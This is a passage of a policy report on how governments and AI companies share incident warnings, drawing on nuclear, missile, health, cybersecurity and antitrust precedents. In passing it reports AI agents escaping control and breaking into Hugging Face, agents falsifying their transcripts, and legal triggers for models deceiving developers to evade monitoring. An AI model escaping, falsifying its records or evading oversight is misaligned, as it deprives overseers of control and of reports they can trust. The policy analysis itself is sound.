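- the amount and make-up of the release
- the weather
- radiation measurements
- the protective measures it has taken or planned outside the site

A government therefore can't postpone the first message until it understands the cause.

The convention covers any reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites and transport, but not nuclear weapons. States "may" report other nuclear accidents but don't have to. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site near the village of Nyonoksa killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Officials changed their explanation, and within days several Russian stations that monitor for nuclear tests stopped sending data abroad. The release was probably too small to require notification under the convention, but the case shows how little information a government may volunteer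 when a weapon is involved.

Other countries can check for a large radioactive release with their own detectors. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia's state nuclear company denied any accident, and nobody could force it to admit one. The convention lets states take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but it also lets them opt out, and the United States, China and the Soviet Union all did.

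An escaped AI agent also leaves traces abroad, in the logs of the systems it contacts, though Transluce's work shows how hard it can be to establish whose agent it was. A convention on AI accidents would therefore give states some way to verify escapes, but almost no way to verify dangerous abilities in unreleased models, because these leave no trace outside the lab.

### Missile notices and the end of New START

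The United States and the Soviet Union created a hotline for their leaders after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow, to handle more routine messages. Staff are on duty at all hours to exchange these messages in agreed formats.

A 1988 agreement requires each country to announce a test of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and where the missile will come down. It does not have to describe the missile's payload or the purpose of the test. The sender gives up very little, because the other side's satellites would detect the launch anyway. It also has a reason to give notice, since an unannounced launch could be mistaken for an attack.

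The centres handled far more messages under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country's long-range nuclear forces. Each country reported the number, location and status of its missiles, launchers and bombers. The State Department had counted more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, or about 2,000 a year, although the Quincy Institute writes of "hundreds of annual notifications". Each side could check many of these messages through short-notice inspections. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, the treaty also forbade interference with the satellites and other technical means that each side used for monitoring.

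Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing the war in Ukraine among other reasons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026).

| Exchange | What it contained | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch notices | Date, launch area and impact area of a test | Russia says it remains committed |
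| Nuclear crisis communication | Urgent messages between the governments | Russia says it remains committed |
| New START data and notifications | Number, location and status of weapons | Russia suspended them in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
| New START inspections | Up to 18 a year | None since March 2020 |

The exchanges that survived contain the least information, and each side has its own reasons to keep them going. The fuller exchange was more useful to analysts, but it depended on a treaty and on relations that the war destroyed.

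China never joined this system. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that China reportedly gave the United States little notice of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026. By May, the five recognised nuclear powers had not all agreed to an American proposal to exchange launch notices. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

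The centres have also handled a warning about hacking. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly sent a message through them about Russian interference in the American election. Russia's answer was noncommittal. In a launch notice, a state describes its own plans, but here the United States was accusing Russia, which had reason to deny it. States may find it easier to agree on notices about their own AI accidents than on a channel for complaints about each other's accidents.

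A notice can still fail if it doesn't get to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia and other countries that it would launch a scientific rocket. The notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

### Reporting a new disease

The International Health Regulations of 2005 give the World Health Organization (WHO) more freedom than the nuclear agency has under the 1986 convention. A government that learns of an unusual outbreak asks four questions:

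- Is it serious?
- Is it unexpected?
- Could it spread abroad?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making that assessment. The WHO can also act on news articles, doctors' messages and other unofficial reports. It asks the government concerned to confirm them, and the government should give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO may keep a source's identity confidential if it has good reason. If the government won't cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO can share the information it has with other countries.

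This worked fairly well on 31 December 2019. The WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and the organisation's monitoring system picked up a report from ProMED, a disease-alert service. On 1 January the WHO asked China for information. China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow, and reported 44 cases.

Unofficial reports were then a poor substitute for cooperation. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. A Shanghai laboratory published the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities ordered it to close the next day. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, though an independent panel later concluded that it could have done so on 22 January. The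 WHO had heard about the outbreak early, but it could not make China provide the details needed to judge the danger.

South Africa followed the regulations and faced travel bans as a result. Its scientists found a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and the government reported it to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the United States soon barred most travellers from eight. Most of the African countries affected had not reported a case. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in a sample taken in the Netherlands on 19 November, before South Africa's report.

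The regulations let governments go further than the WHO advises if they have scientific grounds and explain themselves, but governments face no penalty for doing so without good reason. South Africa's foreign ministry protested that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished". The bans may have slowed the variant's arrival slightly in some places. They also gave governments with good laboratories a reason to wait for another country to report first next time.

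A country that reports a serious AI accident could expect something similar. Other governments might ban its developers' models and present the ban as a safety measure, even if it mostly helped their own companies. States could promise not to restrict a product solely because its home government had promptly reported an incident, but they would be relying on each other's restraint, as South Africa was.

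### The network of testing institutes

Nine countries and the European Commission started the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and in late 2025 they gave it a new name that emphasises measurement. The members, which include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, share research and work on common ways to test advanced models. In joint exercises, for example, they have run the same tests in several languages and compared their methods.

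This should make warnings more useful, since a country that hears a model failed a test learns little unless it knows how hard the test was. But sharing test methods is different from telling one another about incidents. The network also excludes China, an exclusion that MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call unfortunate in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

Several Chinese research institutions present themselves as a counterpart to the foreign institutes through the China AI Safety and Development Association. In 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and some in Washington see it as a rival to American efforts. China and the United States therefore have no shared institute and have to rely mostly on direct talks.

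### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The first official American–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans saw them as specialised work on security. Six months after the talks, the two presidents did agree that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

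Official talks then lapsed until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart them. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Less than a week later, the governments announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

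Little is public about how the channel will work. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

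The channel has continued despite some friction. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent afterwards described Chinese models that attackers were using as "dangerous". But Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms that the AI dialogue began inside the two countries' trade consultations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it. China cut off several military talks in August 2022 after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary hours after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

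Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support without capable agencies produces "a channel rather than a process". Each government needs, in effect, its own fusion centre, with people who can evaluate a model, decide whether an incident is serious enough to report and get permission to report it.

### What Chinese developers report, and to whom

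Chinese developers must tell their own government a lot. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure.

Of China's rules, those on software flaws matter most for sharing warnings abroad. Since September 2021, a company that finds a flaw in its own product has had two days to report it to the industry ministry. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package, and properly reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software.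 The ministry suspended a partnership with the cloud business for six months because it had not also told the government promptly. A Chinese developer that wanted to warn the Frontier Model Forum about a flaw in someone else's product would have to consider both the ban and this precedent.

Chinese institutes publish some safety research. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published tests of dangerous abilities in Chinese and American models. Foreign developers can learn from such work, but publication usually comes too late to serve as an alert.

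American companies don't report to Beijing either, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model. Most contact between specialists happens in unofficial dialogues, such as one the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run for seven years. A participant quoted in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says the dialogue depends on mutual interest, since the two governments don't trust each other on these issues.

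### Why include a rival

Excluding China would leave a large gap in the evidence. Chinese models are close to the American frontier, and anyone can download many of them. An attacker can plan with Claude, switch to a Chinese model when Claude refuses, and leave some of the evidence in each country. Both governments also have reason to fear criminals and terrorists who use AI, so Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considers misuse by such groups the most promising subject for early cooperation. Xiao adds that Hugging Face contained the July break-in with help from an open model by Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

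The danger of misunderstanding is a stronger reason for rival states to share warnings. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, argues that a government with little time and information could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, who could notify each other of major accidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyberattacks and failures in critical infrastructure. These contacts don't require much trust, because a government that receives a false reassurance can still keep investigating.

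### How a rival could use the warning

The main objection is that a warning can be worth more to a rival as intelligence than as a safety notice. A description of how an agent escaped may reveal a flaw that also exists in systems the rival wants to break into. China's reporting rule gives the state early knowledge of flaws that it could use for spying before anyone repairs them. The US National Security Agency likewise kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until someone stole its tool for exploiting it. Other attackers then used the tool in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals.

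The United States might also give away more than it gets. Outsiders can test a Chinese model whose weights are public without help from its developer, but an American report about an unreleased model would give Beijing information it could not easily get otherwise.

States can also use warnings to gain an advantage in commercial disputes. In 2026 China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the product internally. American officials considered security reviews of Chinese models, and Bessent floated sanctions during the dispute over distillation. Even when a government believes its own warnings, its rival may have reason to doubt them. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually let a state prove a narrow technical claim without revealing its evidence, but they could not prove that the state had reported everything it knew.

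These objections are persuasive against sharing capability tests, jailbreaks or intelligence about suspects. They are weaker against a short notice about an accident in progress. Such a notice could give:

- the time an agent escaped and whether it is still running
- the internet addresses and accounts it is using
- the kinds of systems it has reached
- a contact who is on duty

A warning from one state to another could omit the model's name, its test results and how it escaped. As with a missile launch, the recipient could see much of this in its own logs once it knew where to look.

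A spy agency could abuse the system by passing off a deliberate intrusion as an accident, but it would then have to identify the addresses it was using and withdraw, losing the access it had gained. A government seems more likely to stay silent about a real accident, either because it hopes nobody will notice or because the developer has not told it. For example, Washington could not have warned Australia about OpenAI's agents in June unless OpenAI had told it about them.

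Such notices would also do little to pool partial warning signs. The launch notices, the nuclear convention and the planned American–Chinese channel concern events a government already recognises as serious. Only the health regulations give a hub the right to collect weak, unofficial reports and ask a government about them, and neither the United States nor China has proposed giving anyone a similar right for AI.

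## Do rivals contribute without being compelled?

Most existing channels for AI warnings depend on companies volunteering what they know. Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that companies are more candid when they don't fear a penalty. Supporters of compulsory reporting reply that some companies will share nothing, and that those that do share will leave out whatever they most want to hide.

### Why silence can pay

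Suppose six AI companies each have one warning. A company that shares its warning loses 3 units in staff time, legal risk and exposed secrets, while each of the other five gains 1. Each report therefore leaves the group 2 units better off.

| Other companies that report | Payoff if a company reports | Payoff if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |

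A company gets 3 more by staying silent than by reporting, whatever the others do. But if all six stay silent, each gets 0, compared with 2 if all six report.

The result can change if the companies deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose they have new warnings every quarter and permanently cut off any company they catch staying silent. A company that keeps reporting gets 2 each quarter, while a silent one gets 5 once and then nothing. If a benefit next quarter is worth a fraction d of the same benefit now, reporting pays when

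2 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 5

so d must be at least 0.6. Most companies would easily meet that condition, but it assumes that the others always notice silence. If they notice with probability p, d must be at least 3 ÷ (3 + 2p). When they catch only one silence in ten, that comes to 0.94 a quarter, or about 0.77 a year. A company racing to release its next model may not value next year that highly.

Silence about AI incidents is hard to notice, as the long delays before outsiders found the 2026 hacking attempts on public websites show.

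The hub could instead collect all the reports before releasing any, and give nothing to a company that sent nothing. If the other five contribute, a company gets 2 for reporting and 0 for silence. But with only four contributors, each would break even, and with three, each would have a net loss, so the scheme could collapse if two companies left. Because no company wants to go first, they also have good reason to commit at once, as the Frontier Model Forum's members did in 2025. Exclusion has other drawbacks. A company could qualify by sending something trivial, an honest company might have nothing to send, and an excluded developer's customers would lose protection too.

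A company needs no such pressure if reporting brings it a private benefit greater than the cost of 3. Developers that share evidence of distillation want help catching the people copying their models. Pilots who report to NASA gain some protection from penalties. A fine for failing to report can have the same effect, but if the authorities discover only one failure in ten, the fine has to exceed 30 to outweigh the cost.

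Laboratory experiments have found similar behaviour. In one published in 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave groups of four people tokens to keep or put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every member, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off. Contributions fell over repeated rounds when players couldn't punish one another, and were much higher when they could pay to do so. Players could see one another's contributions, whereas AI companies usually can't see what their rivals are withholding.

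### Two economic theories of sharing

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on preventing break-ins. Each wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, which is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the damage. When a firm shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other firm. In the simplest version, if a firm shares half of its knowledge, each dollar it spends protects the other firm as much as 50 cents of that firm's own spending would.

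Suppose each firm would spend $12 million on its own. If both share half, each spends

(12 − 0.5 × 12) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = $8 million

and gets protection worth another $4 million from its partner. Both are as safe as before, at two-thirds of the cost. Now suppose the first firm stops sharing. The second has to go back to spending $12 million, half of which still benefits the first, so the first can cut its own spending to $6 million. The second firm now gets nothing in return for sharing. If it stops too, both are back to spending $12 million.

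In the general version, sharing can make a firm more or less secure, but it always lowers the firm's total expected cost. Even so, if the firms choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything.

This theory deliberately leaves out rivalry by assuming that a firm's profits do not change when the other firm suffers a break-in. Gordon and colleagues point out that a firm that profited from a rival's break-in would have a further reason not to share what it knows.

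The proposed remedy would have the hub charge each member for the losses the others actually suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the others' expected losses if every member did what was best for the group. Each firm would then have a reason to care about all the members' losses, and the expected charges and subsidies would cancel out if they all acted this way. But the hub would need to know each firm's chance of a break-in at every level of spending. The scheme would also ignore harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

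*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms that sell similar products. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. Sharing is risky because customers may leave if news of a firm's break-ins leaks, but it also reassures the other firm's customers and so increases demand for that firm's product.

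A firm can gain from sharing that helps its rival. When demand for the rival's product rises, the rival can charge more, and the first firm can then raise its own price. The gain is largest when the products are close substitutes, because the firms would otherwise keep undercutting each other. In this theory, stronger competition therefore leads to more sharing. Larger firms also share more, and sharing by one firm encourages the other to do the same.

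Whether rivals share voluntarily in these models depends heavily on the assumptions. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the first bit of sharing brings more benefit than risk and the last bit more risk than benefit, so their firms always share something but never everything. If sharing instead reduces demand for the other firm's product, the only equilibrium in which both firms behave alike is no sharing. Even in the favourable case, a hub would have to offer extra incentives to achieve the amount of sharing that is best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the contrast with the earlier theory mainly to these effects on demand, which Gordon and colleagues left out.

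For AI, the effect on demand probably depends on the warning. Evidence about customers who copy models helps every developer's business. But a company's warning that its own unreleased model can plan an attack may frighten customers away from the whole industry or attract regulators, and then the second theory also predicts that the company will stay silent. Frontier developers also compete on ability and speed at least as much as on price, so a developer that helps a rival may not face any less competition in return.

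Both of these papers are theoretical, and there is little direct evidence on how rivals behave. *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn) cites a 2001 survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI in which over 90% of respondents had detected a security breach in the previous year, but only about a third reported intrusions to law enforcement. This suggests that firms are generally reluctant to report, though they may tell their peers what they would not tell the police. Participation in the government's Automated Indicator Sharing also fell sharply after 2020, although it was free and anonymous.

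### False alarms and flattering reports

Both theories measure how much a firm shares but leave out the possibility that it lies. Gordon and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Ziv of trade associations whose members tell one another their production costs. Each member has a reason to understate its costs, so that competitors expect it to sell more and leave it a larger share of the market. Ziv's solution is to charge a higher fee to members that report lower costs, which makes lying expensive.

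An AI company could understate the danger of its own model to avoid pressure to slow down. It could also exaggerate the danger of a promising line of research to keep rivals from pursuing it.

A company could gain even more from a false alarm about a rival's product. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith over the finding that led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and as an investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose too. But other companies could see how much damage one warning can do to a competitor.

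Even a few false alarms make honest warnings less useful. If companies invented warnings in another 10% of innocent cases, the likelihood ratio in the worked example at the start would fall from 4 to 2.

A selective report is harder to deal with because everything in it may be true. A developer could describe nine attacks that its safeguards blocked and leave out the tenth, which succeeded. It could also wait until it had fixed a problem, then report the problem and the repair together.

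A hub can make selective reporting harder by asking for a fixed set of records, such as every alert above a certain severity, instead of letting contributors choose. Airlines already pool their flight data in a similar way. The hub could guard against false alarms by keeping a private record of how often each contributor has been right, and by letting the accused developer test the evidence before anyone orders a halt. Testing the evidence would take time, though, and there may not be enough in a real emergency.

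### What the law already requires

Three American states and the European Union now require frontier developers to report some incidents.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
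| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has grounds for a reasonable belief | As in New York | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
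| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Duty to tell other developers | None | None | None | None |
| First anonymised summary | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 | No date set |

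The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

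A catastrophic risk here is the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four triggers and 24-hour rule. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York amended its law partly to match California's definitions. A mistake in those definitions therefore affects all three states.

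*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, now calls this a mistake. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face. The law's fourth trigger comes closest to applying, since some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, but the developer itself first judges whether the risk was materially higher. A California Assembly analysis records that amendments had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, and had reduced the maximum fine from $10 million.

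The EU's law covers more kinds of harm, including serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under its voluntary code of practice, a company has two days to report such a disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The law exempts much research and testing before a model's release, so it may not cover an accident during an internal evaluation.

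When each deadline starts also matters. California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but does not say whether an incident counts as discovered if one team has seen it and the company's leaders have not. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by postponing a conclusion.

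The state fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no fine if they don't. The bad publicity from admitting an incident could easily cost a large company more than the maximum penalty, so whether it reports depends largely on how it thinks the public would react to a cover-up.

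Anyone may report an incident to the three states, which could help if a developer stays silent but also lets a rival raise a false alarm. The states forbid developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban covers only what a developer says about its own models.

All three states can pass reports to other government bodies, but nobody has to warn another developer. A competitor may learn of an incident only from an annual summary without names, which would come too late to prompt a quick search like Anthropic's in July 2026.

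California and New York also require something closer to an early warning. Even if nothing has gone wrong, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that has not assessed this risk has nothing to send. Summaries are normally due every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's office must agree to it.

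There is no published total of the reports made under these laws. The state's register entry for the summary, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no filing so far.

### Whether broad duties discourage early warnings

The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad reporting duties make companies less willing to volunteer early signals. It also warns that reports will be unreliable if officials expect a full analysis of the cause on a tight deadline. Vague definitions, it adds, will make reports hard to compare because companies will interpret them differently.

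The point about deadlines is weak against the state laws. A report to New York needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, and the company can amend it later. The point about vagueness is stronger, since two companies could easily disagree about what counts as a "materially increased" risk. But the state duties are narrow, so the Forum's main argument is in effect a warning against extending them to near misses.

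Some developers want a stronger law anyway. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". OpenAI had reason to look cooperative at the time, but the request also makes sense in the six-company example, where each company would rather all six be bound by a rule than all six stay silent. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

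One objection to voluntary reporting is that contributors leave out what embarrasses them most, and the record partly supports this. The Forum has published no example of a member warning the others that its own model had escaped. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the June intrusion until September. Anthropic, however, published its three incidents a week after it began looking for them. This may have been easier because OpenAI had already admitted to something worse.

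The failure to warn anyone before the Hugging Face break-in does not settle whether rivals will share warnings voluntarily, because neither a duty nor a promise to warn others could have helped until OpenAI's leaders understood what their staff had seen.

Aviation offers a rough comparison. Near Reagan National Airport, controllers filed more than three times as many mandatory as voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters, over roughly similar periods. But judging by flight-path records, both kinds of report seem to have missed most of the danger.

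AI researchers could make a similar comparison by taking incidents discovered by outsiders such as Transluce and checking how many the developer had already reported, to whom and how soon. They would need access to confidential reports, or at least for the hub to confirm whether each incident had been reported. If developers had volunteered most of their minor incidents but few of the serious ones, that would favour compulsory reporting.

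The New York and Illinois laws will provide another test when they take effect in January 2027. If the Forum is right, its members should share fewer near misses once the new duties apply, especially those that come close to the legal triggers. The Forum could publish monthly counts from before and after the change without naming anyone, and researchers could then check for a drop. A steady count would not prove that wider duties are harmless, because these laws cover so little.

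## Does the law punish those who share?

An AI company that warns its rivals may fear that competition authorities will treat the exchange as collusion. If the company is disclosing its own mistake, it may also fear that a regulator or a victim will use the admission against it. Congress could remove the first fear by exempting such warnings from competition law, but the company would still have the second.

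### What rivals may tell one another

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American courts usually judge such agreements in one of two ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide a market or limit output are normally illegal whatever the companies' reasons, or "illegal per se". Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and private companies can all sue. A private plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times its losses.

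Companies can weaken competition just by exchanging information, and even an honest safety warning can do this if it reveals a commercial plan. Suppose Lab A charges $10 for a certain amount of use and plans to cut the price to $8 because it expects Lab B to release a better model next month. Lab B then warns Lab A that the new model has failed a safety test and will be six months late. Lab A no longer needs the cut and keeps charging $10. Neither company has promised anything, but customers pay 25% more than they would have.

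Whether sharing is legal depends heavily on how old and how detailed the information is. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who sent their association daily reports of individual sales and estimates of future production. Four years later it allowed makers of maple flooring to exchange average costs and figures on past sales that did not name the customers.

Until 2023 the agencies also had a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and wages. They wrote it for health care, but other industries followed it. They would not normally challenge a survey if:

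- a third party ran it
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five companies contributed to each figure, and none accounted for more than a quarter of it
- nobody could work out what any one company had submitted

A hub for AI warnings would often fail these tests. A warning is usually most useful in its first few days, and one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members could easily account for more than a quarter of all incidents. But a count of escaped agents is far less useful for predicting prices than a wage survey is for predicting wages, so failing the tests would not make the exchange illegal.

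### When a third party runs the exchange

Agri Stats collects detailed figures from American meat processors and sells them reports comparing their businesses. The Justice Department sued it in September 2023. According to the department's complaint, the processors that took part sold more than 90% of the country's broiler chickens. The reports left out company names, but processors could often identify their competitors. The department alleged that processors used the reports to raise prices and hold back supply, and that Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to meat buyers. Agri Stats denied breaking the law. In May 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case.

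An independent hub that removes names could face a similar accusation if it told AI companies about one another's prices, release dates or planned spending on computers. Cryptography would not necessarily solve this, because an average of next year's prices would help rivals raise them even if it were computed without revealing any one company's figures.

### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

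In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful. One covered partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the leading AI developers. Companies also lost the guidelines' explanation of how the agencies would analyse other collaborations.

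*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the agencies said the withdrawn guidelines relied on outdated policies and no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. He now chairs the FTC, and in February 2026 the two agencies sought public comment on new guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other groups asked that the new guidelines cover AI security. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published by Just Security after a bill on the subject reached Congress in July, reports that the agencies had not yet issued any guidance on AI security.

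Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan, but the answer often takes months. They can also notify the antitrust agencies of a joint research venture under a 1993 law. Courts then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and the companies can limit any damages to actual losses. But this protection requires a contract and does not cover agreements to hold back products. It would suit a planned series of joint tests better than an urgent call from one security team to another.

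### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Cybersecurity has had its own antitrust exemption for most of the past decade. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies found that some companies were not sharing threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop legitimate exchanges, but their statement could not bind states or private plaintiffs. Congress created the exemption the next year in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

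The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the government. U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* contains this permission and the antitrust exemption. U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. Officials may not use indicators shared with the government to regulate a company's lawful activities, but they may use them to inform new cybersecurity rules. The Act also exempts shared information from public records laws and creates no duty to act on a warning.

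In return, a company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* also excludes exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans from the exemption.

Many AI warning signs fall outside the Act because of how it defines a threat. U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limits the term to actions that may harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. A jailbreak that makes a model reveal another customer's files easily fits this definition, but one that makes it explain how to grow a dangerous virus probably doesn't, because the computers are unharmed. The definition also excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service, so it's unclear whether some distillation counts as a threat.

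Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. But he also wants Congress to add distillation, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). According to Just Security, however, the Act does not cover the current AI risks.

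### Two lapses and a deadline

The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November in the bill that reopened the federal government (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). On 3 February, President Trump signed a renewal that lasted until 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Another temporary funding law then moved the deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

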